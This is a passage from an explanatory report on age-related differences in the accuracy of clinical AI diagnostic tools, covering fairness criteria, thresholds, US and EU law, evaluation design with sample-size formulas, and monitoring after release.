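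If a calibrated tool gives the same average probability to affected children and affected adults (m₁), and the same average probability to unaffected children and unaffected adults (m₀), then prevalence must be the same in both age groups, unless the tool is perfect (m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0). So when prevalence differs, an imperfect calibrated tool must have a different m₁ or m₀ for children than for adults.

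To see what each choice would mean for the adults, suppose that the tool's scores follow the same two bell curves at both ages, one for affected people and one for unaffected people. The children's results stay as they were. The clinic can then choose what the adults will have in common with them:

| Kept equal to the children's | Affected adults found, of 200 | Unaffected adults flagged | PPV in adults |
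|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | 180 (90%) | 4,990 | 3.5% |
| Probability at which the tool flags someone | 137 (69%) | 738 | 16% |
| PPV | 115 (58%) | 314 | 27% |

Under the first policy, the tool flags adults with as little as a 0.34% chance of the disorder but does not flag a child with a 3% chance. The second policy treats people with the same risk alike but misses 43 more affected adults. The third makes a positive result equally reliable at both ages but misses the most.

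The best fairness criterion depends on what follows a positive result. Equal sensitivity matters most when the next step is a cheap blood test and a missed case can be fatal. Equal PPV matters more when the next step is risky or expensive. A doctor who wants to combine the tool's output with other evidence needs calibrated probabilities, whatever the threshold.

### Should the threshold depend on age?

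D-Score tends to give healthy adults higher scores than healthy children, so separate thresholds could make its error rates more equal. Yang and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in CheXzero, a model that reads chest X-rays. The groups in which it missed disease most often, including patients aged 18 to 40, also had the lowest false-positive rates. Separate thresholds would at least shift the balance between these two kinds of error, although differences in disease between the ages could produce the same pattern.

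Thresholds can also differ because mistakes cost different amounts. If finding a case brings a benefit B and a false alarm has a cost C, a test is worthwhile when the probability of the disorder is above

C / (B + C).

Suppose B is 99 times C for an infant in danger of a metabolic crisis and 19 times C for an adult with a slower disease. The thresholds are then 1% and 5%. A doctor who cared equally about both patients would still use different thresholds for them.

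The main practical objection is that nobody can set a threshold reliably from a handful of patients. If researchers have ten affected older adults and set the threshold just low enough to flag nine of them, the sensitivity in that group is 90%, but in new patients it would average 82%, with a 95% range from about 55% to 97%. For many rare disorders, nobody has data on more than ten older adults.

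Fixed age bands also produce odd results at their edges. The same ECG could be classified as normal the day before a patient's 60th birthday and abnormal the day after. A threshold that changes smoothly with age avoids this, but researchers need even more data to estimate it.

A new threshold also cannot improve how well the tool ranks patients. Kundu and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with age and was 51% in white patients aged 80 and over, compared with 68% across all patients. A separate threshold for the oldest patients raised sensitivity by 4.71% and lowered specificity by 0.41%, but sensitivity was still well below the overall average.

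Lowering the threshold may still be the right remedy. Kundu and colleagues had set the original threshold to maximise the F1 score, which balances sensitivity against PPV, rather than to equalise sensitivity across ages. Specificity in the oldest group was still about 99% after the change, so there was room to lower the threshold further. The AUC also rose with age, which suggests that the network could rank older patients' images well.

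Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on prevalence. The oldest group had 476 positive and 9,488 negative images. If the published changes are in percentage points, the new threshold would detect about 22 more positive images and wrongly flag about 39 more negative ones, or fewer than two false alarms per extra detection. For a disorder that affects 0.2% of people, the same changes would detect nine more patients per 100,000 people tested and cause 409 more false alarms, about 43 per extra patient.

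### Closing the gap by making one group worse off

The two-syndrome classifier identified 22q11.2 deletion in 75% of affected people under 35 and 50% of affected older adults. A developer could easily close this gap by programming it to discard a third of its correct results in the younger patients. Of every 100 affected younger people, 25 more would then go undiagnosed, and no older adult would benefit.

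A developer who trains a tool to minimize the accuracy gap between ages can unintentionally narrow it by making the tool less accurate for the age group it diagnosed better. The developer can guard against this by requiring that accuracy not fall at any age, and by publishing the accuracy for each age as well as the gap.

The objection is weaker when patients compete for the same follow-up. If a genetics clinic has 100 appointments a month and children flagged by the tool take 95 of them, flagging fewer children would leave fewer appointments for children but more for adults. Whether that is fair depends on how many true cases the clinic finds per appointment in each age group and how much a diagnosis helps those patients.

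### Should doctors withhold a tool at ages where it is weak?

Withholding a weak tool helps patients only if doctors do better without it. Geneticists recognised 22q11.2 deletion in older adults no more often than the classifier did, and they raised more false alarms. A rule against using the classifier on people over 35 would therefore not have helped doctors find more patients with the deletion.

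Studies of chest X-rays have had conflicting results. The model that Li and colleagues tested was more accurate than three unaided radiologists in every age group, especially from age 80. When the radiologists used it, the accuracy gap between their best and worst age groups narrowed to between 8.5 and 10.8 percentage points. The model's accuracy declined with age, but withholding it from the oldest patients to protect them would have hurt them.

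Yang and colleagues found the opposite with the older CheXzero. On 666 images, the difference in missed disease between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 was larger for the model than for radiologists. On a Spanish collection, the gap between young and very old adults was over 20 percentage points for 45 of 48 findings. Some findings had little more than 100 images across all ages, so the individual gaps are unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain so many large ones. The two studies used different models and images, so a hospital can't assume either result applies to its own tool.

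How doctors use the result can matter as much as how accurate it is. Suppose a doctor and a tool each recognise half of affected adults, and their mistakes are independent. Ordering a DNA test whenever the doctor suspects the disorder or the tool flags it would find 75% of affected adults, while requiring both would find only 25%. In practice, the same faces tend to be hard for both, so the two figures would be closer together. Testing when only the tool flags the disorder adds false alarms, but letting the tool overrule the doctor's suspicion would miss many more affected patients.

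A negative result from a weak tool deserves particularly little trust. If a doctor thinks an adult has a 10% chance of a disorder, a negative result from a tool with 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity lowers the chance only to about 6%. With 90% sensitivity, it would fall to about 1%. A hospital could therefore let doctors act on positive results in adults but tell them not to rule out a disorder because of a negative one. When nobody has measured a tool's accuracy at some age, even this policy is a guess, and there is a stronger case for restricting the tool to research until someone has.

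### US law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by age, among other grounds, in health programmes that receive federal money. The detailed federal regulations, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), specifically prohibit discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which include both software and paper checklists. The regulations apply to hospitals and other bodies that receive the money, but generally not to a company that only sells a tool or a person who asks a chatbot about symptoms at home.

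Since May 2025, these bodies have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use age as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This duty fits the problem poorly because it depends on whether age is an input. A language model that reads "a 40-year-old woman" clearly uses age, but the Mayo network does not receive the patient's age. A hospital could therefore argue that the duty does not apply to the network, although its false alarms vary with age. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.

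In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the rules that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The rest remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). In July 2026, HHS (2026), the US health department, announced the end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI, which covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact occurs when a policy harms one group more than others without singling it out. A separate law, the Age Discrimination Act, covers age.

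The department's rules under that Act, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Age in Programs or Activities* (1982), prohibit actions that have the effect of denying people benefits because of their age. The notice that introduced the rules, HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Age in Programs or Activities*, says the Act protects people of all ages, so children as well as older people could complain.

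However, the exceptions are broad. A hospital may use age as a stand-in for another characteristic if it meets four conditions: age actually serves as a measure of it, the programme needs to measure it, age is a reasonable way to do so, and measuring it directly in each person is impractical. A higher D-Score threshold for adults might qualify, with age standing in for normal facial ageing. An ECG threshold that used age as a stand-in for high blood pressure might not, because a nurse can measure blood pressure in a minute.

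A hospital may also rely on a factor other than age, even if this affects some ages more than others, as long as the factor has a direct and substantial connection to the programme's normal operation. ECG voltages probably meet this test. Using a tool that is much less accurate at one age can therefore be lawful, but the hospital has to prove that an exception applies. Special benefits for children or the elderly are presumed lawful, which would help a hospital defend a children-only screening programme.

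Patients may struggle to use these rights. They have 180 days after first learning of the discrimination to file a complaint, but a patient whose disorder a tool missed is unlikely to know that the tool was used.

### EU law

The EU has no equivalent rule on age discrimination by clinical tools. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits age discrimination but binds national governments only when they apply EU law. A 2000 EU directive bans age discrimination only at work, and a 2008 proposal to extend that protection to healthcare stalled because it needed every member state's agreement. Some countries have broader laws of their own.

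EU product rules address accuracy gaps more directly. The medical device regulation already requires manufacturers to state which patients a device is for and to support their claims with clinical evidence. For medical AI that needs outside certification, the AI Act also requires developers to check their data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination and, where appropriate, to tell users how the system performs for specific groups. But the Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices only from August 2027, and the European Commission has since proposed a further delay.

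## How to design an evaluation by age

Many published studies leave out the information readers need to compare accuracy at different ages. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI*, reviewed 81 studies on diagnosing rare diseases in children, and 34 of them gave no ages in numbers. Only 21 included external validation, a test on data from another source. Only 12 had a prospective part, in which researchers collect new cases instead of relying on old ones. Age information is also missing for most commercial AI devices. Fewer than 19% of those approved in the United States came with it, according to a review cited by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*.

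Without the ages, nobody can reanalyse the results later. The main decisions therefore have to come before data collection.

### Intended use and age at use

An evaluation plan starts with the decision the tool will inform. A facial analysis tool might help a paediatrician choose which children to send for a DNA test, or help a geneticist choose between syndromes for a patient who clearly has one. Zhao and colleagues recommend judging a screening tool mainly by its sensitivity, its calibration, the reliability of its negative results and the work its false alarms create. A tool that suggests diagnoses needs good top-k accuracy, including on difficult cases.

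The plan also has to state the age at which doctors will use the tool. This can differ from the age when signs began and from the age at diagnosis, and a dataset may record only one of the three. If a database lists a 45-year-old woman but her photograph was taken when she was eight, that photograph tests the tool on a child. Similarly, a test of screening at age 5 has to exclude everything doctors added to the health records after that age.

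### Age groups and age as a curve

Researchers should choose age groups based on what doctors know about the disorder, before seeing any results. For Pompe disease, they should use a boundary at 12 months, because the infantile-onset form affects the heart before that age. A group of "children under 5" would combine two very different illnesses. For hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a boundary near the start of adolescence makes more sense, because the heart muscle often thickens from then on. Researchers who choose boundaries after seeing the results can easily, even unintentionally, choose ones that make a gap in accuracy between age groups appear or disappear.

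Any grouping loses information, so an additional analysis can treat age as continuous, for example with the model

log(s / (1 − s)) = f(age),

where s is the sensitivity at a given age and f is a smooth curve fitted to the results of the affected people. (The logarithm keeps s between 0 and 100%.) Suppose sensitivity falls steadily from 90% at age 20 to 50% at 60. A single group of everyone from 20 to 60 would show about 70%, while the curve would show the fall. The curve is only a guess at ages where the study had few patients, so it needs an interval around it and a count of patients along the axis.

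### Patients and controls

The affected people in the study should resemble the patients doctors will use the tool on, including those with few or mild signs. The controls should be the same ages, attend the same clinics and have conditions that doctors could confuse with the disorder, because healthy volunteers would make the test too easy. For an infant with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, a good control is an infant who has a heart defect but not the deletion. For an adult, it might be someone whose low calcium or learning disability has a different cause.

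The images should also come from the same sources at every age. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which public collection a chest X-ray came from, and it was almost perfect. A diagnostic network could pick up the same differences in equipment and processing. If a study took photographs of children from a hospital and photographs of adults from journals, an apparent effect of age could be due to the source.

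### The same reference standard at every age

In *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist*, Collins, Moons, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to report whether they established the diagnosis in the same way in different groups. Suppose that 100 adults in a study have a disorder and the tool flags 60 of them. Doctors order a DNA test for everyone the tool flags and for a random fifth of the rest. They find the 60 and about eight of the other 40, so the sensitivity appears to be 60 out of 68, or 88%, when it is really 60%. If every child in the study has the DNA test, the figure for children won't be inflated in this way.

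Because the doctors chose the fifth at random, researchers can correct the estimate by counting each of the eight people five times:

60 / (60 + 5 × 8) = 60%.

This correction fails if the doctors tested only the adults who looked affected.

### One patient, one side of the split

All of a patient's photographs, ECGs or visits should go in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the tool can do well by recognising the person instead of the disorder. This risk is especially high in studies of ageing, because they collect pictures of the same person over many years. For inherited disorders, relatives should also be kept in the same set, since a mother's photograph in the training data could help the tool diagnose her daughter in the test data.

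Testing at hospitals that supplied no training data removes most of this risk. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends separate test sites in general and suggests that at least three, in different parts of the country, may be appropriate.

Several pictures of one patient also provide less information than pictures of several patients. If results from the same person have a correlation of ρ, then m pictures of each of n people are worth about

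n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent people. With three pictures of each of 62 people and a correlation of 0.7, the 186 pictures are worth about 78 people.

### How many patients each age group needs

To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a study needs about

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

affected people. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 61.5, so 62 people in each age group. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the number to 246.

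Comparing two age groups takes more people, because both estimates are uncertain. If the true sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, with an average of s̄, each group needs about

n = [1.96√(2s̄(1 − s̄)) + 0.84√(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂))]² / (s₁ − s₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| Aim | Affected people needed |
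|---|---|
| Estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 points | 62 per group |
| Estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points | 246 per group |
| Detect a difference between 75% and 50% | 58 per group |
| Detect a difference between 90% and 70% | 62 per group |
| Detect a difference between 90% and 80% | 199 per group |
| Show that two groups at 90% differ by less than 10 points | 155 per group |

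Duong and colleagues saw a gap of 75% versus 50% in 22q11.2 deletion. Detecting a true gap that large would have taken 58 people in each group, but their study had 40 in one and 10 in the other.

Extra children can't fully make up for having too few adults. Even with an unlimited number of children, detecting a difference between 90% and 80% sensitivity would take roughly 100 adults. The same calculation applies to specificity and the number of controls, but controls are usually much easier to find.

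### When a rare disorder has too few patients

An evaluation should pool patients from many hospitals, and each hospital should contribute patients of several ages. Otherwise, researchers won't be able to separate the effect of age from the effect of the hospital.

Researchers can also pool disorders that change similarly with age, using categories like those of Othman and colleagues. Ten disorders with 20 affected adults each would provide 200 adults. The result would be an average for that class of disorders, so a tool could still do badly on one of them. The mix of disorders must also be the same at each age.

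A hierarchical model shares information between age groups without treating them as identical. It assumes that the groups' sensitivities vary around a common average, and pulls each group's estimate towards that average. On the log-odds scale, log(s / (1 − s)), the estimate for a group is

w × (the group's own result) + (1 − w) × (the common average), with w = τ² / (τ² + v),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true values between groups and v is the variance of the group's own result. A small group has a large v, so its estimate depends mostly on the average.

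The classifier found five of the ten older adults with 22q11.2 deletion, which gives log-odds of 0 and v = 0.4. If the common average is the 75% found in younger people, the model's estimate for older adults is 66% when τ is 0.5 and 58% when τ is 1. Five age groups provide little information about τ, so the estimate depends heavily on the value assumed for it. The model also moves an unusual group's estimate towards the others, which can hide the gap that researchers are looking for. To keep that gap visible, they should publish the raw counts beside the model's estimates.

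If none of this provides enough patients, the researchers should report that the tool's accuracy at that age is unknown. They can still publish the counts by age so that others can combine them with later studies. For very rare disorders, an exact age might identify a patient. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, recommend reporting such details only for groups when they could identify someone.

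### Comparing the ages

Researchers should report sensitivity and specificity for each age at the threshold doctors will use. Choosing the best threshold for each age from the test results would make the tool look better than it is. If the study recruited equal numbers of affected people and controls, researchers have to weight the two groups to match their real proportions in the clinic before assessing calibration. Otherwise, the tool will seem to underestimate everyone's risk.

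A comparison between ages needs a confidence interval for the difference between them, rather than a separate p-value for each age. Duong and colleagues' classifier significantly outperformed the geneticists on children with 22q11.2 deletion but not on adolescents. This does not show that its advantage was larger in children, because effects of nearly the same size can be significant in one group and not in the other.

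An interaction test compares the groups directly. Let D be 1 for affected people and 0 for controls, and let A be 1 for adults and 0 for children. The model is

log-odds of a flag = b₀ + b₁D + b₂A + b₃DA.

If b₃ is not zero, the tool separates affected people from controls better at one age than at the other. But b₃ can be close to zero even when sensitivity and specificity differ by age. For example, a tool might have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in children, but 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity in adults. The odds of a flag would then be 81 times as high for an affected child as for an unaffected one (9 × 9), and 76 times as high for adults (4 × 19). These ratios are so close that b₃ is almost zero, yet the tool misses 20% of affected adults and only 10% of affected children. Researchers should therefore also test whether sensitivity and specificity each differ by age.

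To show that a model performs about equally well at two ages, researchers need an equivalence test with a margin set in advance, say 10 points. Performance counts as equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and 10 points. A 90% interval is enough because the method uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. The difference for Llama-2's management plans was not significant, but it would fail this test because its interval ran from −8 to 23 points.

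Five age groups form ten pairs. If researchers test every pair at the 5% level and age has no effect, the chance of finding at least one "significant" gap is between a quarter and a third. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, detecting a difference between 90% and 80% would then take 338 affected people per group instead of 199. Naming one main comparison in advance and labeling the rest as secondary requires fewer people.

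Splitting age groups by sex or ancestry quickly increases the number of patients a study needs. Five age groups, two sexes and four ancestries make 40 combinations, and 62 affected people in each would total 2,480, more than are available for most rare disorders. A study can instead estimate the effects of age, sex and ancestry together in one model and choose in advance one or two combinations to examine more closely. To test a language model, researchers can also add pairs of cases that differ only in the stated age, which requires no extra patients.

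### Searching for groups that nobody defined

A tool may work badly for a group that no one thought to define, such as older patients with a particular kind of image. Bissoto and colleagues tested a way to find such groups, using a network that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. An enlarged heart is not specific to genetic disorders, but the method could apply to any large set of images.

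The researchers trained the network on 178,684 X-rays and held out two sets of about 22,000 each. A separate model, trained on ordinary pictures and captions, turned each X-ray into a list of numbers. A clustering program then used these numbers and the network's predictions to sort the first held-out set into 15 groups. The researchers applied the same groups to the second set, which served as the final test, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the test results. For each group, they compared accuracy, sensitivity and specificity with those of all other images, and applied a Bonferroni correction.

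Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded facts such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray. To find out what the images in each group had in common, the researchers checked which recorded facts were unusually frequent. Some groups were mostly side views or patients with medical devices, while others had no clear explanation. To test the method, they added artificial marks to some X-rays, and it correctly separated the images by mark.

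Clustering images can reveal groups with low sensitivity that a simple split by age misses. Splitting the patients at 60 gave a sensitivity of 51% for younger people and 45% for older ones. But when the researchers clustered the images using a model trained on medical images, sensitivity was only 17% in one group of mostly older patients.

Part of this gap may come from the method. The program sorts images partly by the network's predictions, so it can gather low-scoring images into one group, which will have a low sensitivity almost by definition. Another group contained mostly high-scoring images and had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. The AUC was 0.79 in the group of older patients and 0.86 overall, which suggests a smaller problem than the sensitivity does.

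The method also needs far more data than most studies of genetic disorders have. The smallest group in the test contained 223 X-rays. Splitting 200 affected people into 15 groups would leave about 13 in each. For now, the method suits ECGs and health records better than photographs of people with a rare syndrome.

### A complete plan for a 22q11.2 facial tool

Suppose a company has built a facial analysis tool for 22q11.2 deletion syndrome and wants to know at which ages doctors can rely on it. Many affected infants see a doctor because of heart defects or low calcium. Speech and learning problems are more common reasons in schoolchildren, and psychiatric illness becomes more common from adolescence. The company bases its younger age groups on this pattern and divides adults at 40 and 60 because facial ageing might affect the tool.

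| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Use | Advise a doctor for or against a DNA test in a patient with a heart defect, low calcium, a learning disability or psychosis |
| Age groups | Under 2, 2 to 11, 12 to 17, 18 to 39, 40 to 59, 60 and over |
| Affected people | 200 per group up to age 39, and as many as the clinics can find from age 40 |
| Controls | 200 per group (100 from age 60) with similar problems but no deletion |
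| Reference standard | The same DNA test for everyone |
| Photographs | One new photograph per person, at 12 clinics that supplied no training data |
| Threshold | The one in the product, fixed before the test |
| Main comparison | Sensitivity at 18 to 39 against 2 to 11 |
| Secondary comparisons | Under 2, 12 to 17 and 40 to 59, each against 2 to 11 |
| Equivalence margin | 10 percentage points |

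The researchers also write down in advance what each result will mean:

- Doctors may use both positive and negative results at an age if the whole 95% interval is above 75% for sensitivity and above 80% for specificity. Under age 2, sensitivity has to be above 85%, because missing a heart or calcium problem is more dangerous in an infant.
- If only specificity passes, a positive result can prompt a DNA test, but a negative result must not prevent one.
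- If specificity fails, doctors do not use the tool at that age.
- If an age group has fewer than 50 affected people, the tool stays in research at that age, whatever the percentages.

The invented results below assume that, at every age, 2% of the patients who would be tested in practice have the deletion. A well-calibrated tool's predicted risks would therefore average 2%.

| Age | Affected, flagged | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Controls, not flagged | Specificity (95% interval) | Average stated risk | Decision |
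|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 168 of 200 | 84% (78–88) | 178 of 200 | 89% (84–93) | 1.8% | Positive results only |
| 2 to 11 | 182 of 200 | 91% (86–94) | 184 of 200 | 92% (87–95) | 2.0% | Positive and negative results |
| 12 to 17 | 178 of 200 | 89% (84–93) | 180 of 200 | 90% (85–93) | 2.0% | Positive and negative results |
| 18 to 39 | 156 of 200 | 78% (72–83) | 176 of 200 | 88% (83–92) | 1.7% | Positive results only |
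| 40 to 59 | 37 of 64 | 58% (46–69) | 182 of 200 | 91% (86–94) | 1.4% | Positive results only |
| 60 and over | 5 of 9 | 56% (27–81) | 84 of 100 | 84% (76–90) | 2.3% | Research only |

In the main comparison, the tool's sensitivity is 13 percentage points lower at ages 18 to 39 than at ages 2 to 11 (95% interval 6 to 20), so it is clearly worse at finding affected young adults than affected children.

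Sensitivity differs by 2 points between adolescents and children. The 90% interval, −3 to 7, lies within the 10-point margin, so the two groups count as equivalent. Sensitivity is 7 points lower in infants than in children (p = 0.03), but this is not a clear difference, because with three secondary comparisons the p-value would have to be below about 0.017. The researchers cannot call infants and children equivalent either, because the 90% interval runs from about 2 to 12 points and so extends past the margin.

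Three age groups get the same decision for different reasons. In infants, the tool fails the stricter rule but would have passed the ordinary one. At 18 to 39, the interval includes 75%, so a larger study might change the decision. At 40 to 59, the whole interval is below 75%, so a larger study probably wouldn't. The company would have to improve the tool for this group, perhaps by training it on more photographs of people that age.

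A negative result at ages 2 to 11 lowers a patient's chance of having the deletion from 2% to 0.2%. At ages 40 to 59, the chance falls only to 0.9%, which is why the decision is that doctors should not rule out the deletion on a negative result. The tool also underestimates the average risk in this older group (1.4% instead of 2%), so it should not show these patients' doctors a probability until the company corrects this underestimate.

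Suppose sensitivity on the smooth curve is 85% at age 18 and 71% at age 39. The group's average of 78% would then describe neither age very well. The researchers should publish the curve, but keep the decision they made in advance and test any new boundary on new patients.

### What reporting standards and device rules require

Researchers who follow *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* describe who the tool is meant for, including their ages where relevant, and any age limits for taking part in the study. They explain how they chose the number of patients and whether pictures of the same person appear in both the training and test data. They also report performance with confidence intervals for important subgroups. The checklist includes age among the characteristics that matter for fairness. But it only covers reporting, so a study with ten older adults could follow every item and still provide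 almost no evidence of how well the tool works for them.

STARD-AI extends STARD 2015, the general checklist for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies, to studies of AI. Its 2021 protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, explains that researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without AI-specific reporting rules. Under STARD 2015, which is available from the EQUATOR Network, researchers describe participants' demographic characteristics and state which analyses of variation in accuracy were planned and which were exploratory.

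STANDING Together, the project that Alderman and colleagues describe, produced 29 recommendations about health datasets with input from more than 350 people. It lists age among the characteristics that a dataset's documentation may need to cover, and it treats very young and very old people as at risk of worse health outcomes everywhere. Dataset compilers should report which groups are missing and why. They should also report whether they merged categories, and explain changes such as recording everyone over 35 as one group.

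The recommendations also cover those who use the data. According to HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025), an article on a health technology news site, developers should compare performance in each group of interest with performance overall. This can make a gap between age groups look smaller than a direct comparison would. If half the affected patients are adults and the tool finds 90% of the children and 60% of the adults, each group is only 15 points from the average of 75%, although the groups are 30 points apart.

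In its draft guidance, FDA recommends that companies describe the ages of the people in their training and test data and explain how well the data represent the intended patients. It also recommends that they analyse performance separately by characteristics such as age, describe the uncertainty in the reference standard, and give a reason for any missing information. These recommendations are not binding. FDA later put the final version on its B-list, which covers guidance it intends to publish if it has the resources.

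Unlike the FDA's draft, the EU's medical device regulation and AI Act are law. None of the three sets a minimum number of patients at each age, so a manufacturer has to justify the number it chooses.

### Monitoring after release

A tool's accuracy can change after release, for instance because a hospital buys new cameras or begins to see older patients. Kundu and colleagues tested a control chart called CUSUM, which adds up small shortfalls until they are too large to put down to chance. After each batch of patients i, the chart for a falling sensitivity is

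Sᵢ = min(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ − μ + k),

where mᵢ is the sensitivity in that batch, μ is the expected sensitivity and k is a small allowance for random variation. The chart raises an alarm when Sᵢ falls below −h. Kundu and colleagues set h to four times the metric's standard deviation.

One test of the chart changed the mix of patients, such as the share in one age group. If a hospital tracks only overall sensitivity, such a change can set off an alarm even though the tool works as well as before at every age. A rise in the number of children can also hide a drop in sensitivity among adults. Hospitals can avoid both problems by keeping one chart for each age group and tracking the age mix separately.

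For rare disorders, even a good chart is slow to detect a fall in sensitivity. If the expected sensitivity is 90% and each batch contains 20 affected adults, the standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20) = 0.067, so h is 0.27. With k = 0.03, a fall in true sensitivity to 75% moves the chart by an average of −0.12 per batch. The alarm then typically comes at the third batch, which takes three years if the hospitals confirm 20 affected adults a year.

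In the meantime, hospitals can track measures such as the share of patients flagged at each age, the quality of the photographs and the share of flagged patients whose DNA test confirms the deletion. None of these identifies the patients the tool misses, so hospitals also need to track later diagnoses among unflagged patients or test a random sample of them.

When monitoring reveals a weak age group, Bissoto and colleagues recommend sending those patients to a specialist instead of relying on the tool. They argue that this would also help meet the AI Act's requirements for human oversight and monitoring after sale. A longer-term fix may involve a new threshold or retraining. In the United States, a company can seek permission for such changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which FDA describes in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control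 Plan* (2025). For the 22q11.2 tool, the plan could allow retraining on more photographs of adults if the new version passes the same tests in every age group, including children, for whom the old version already worked.
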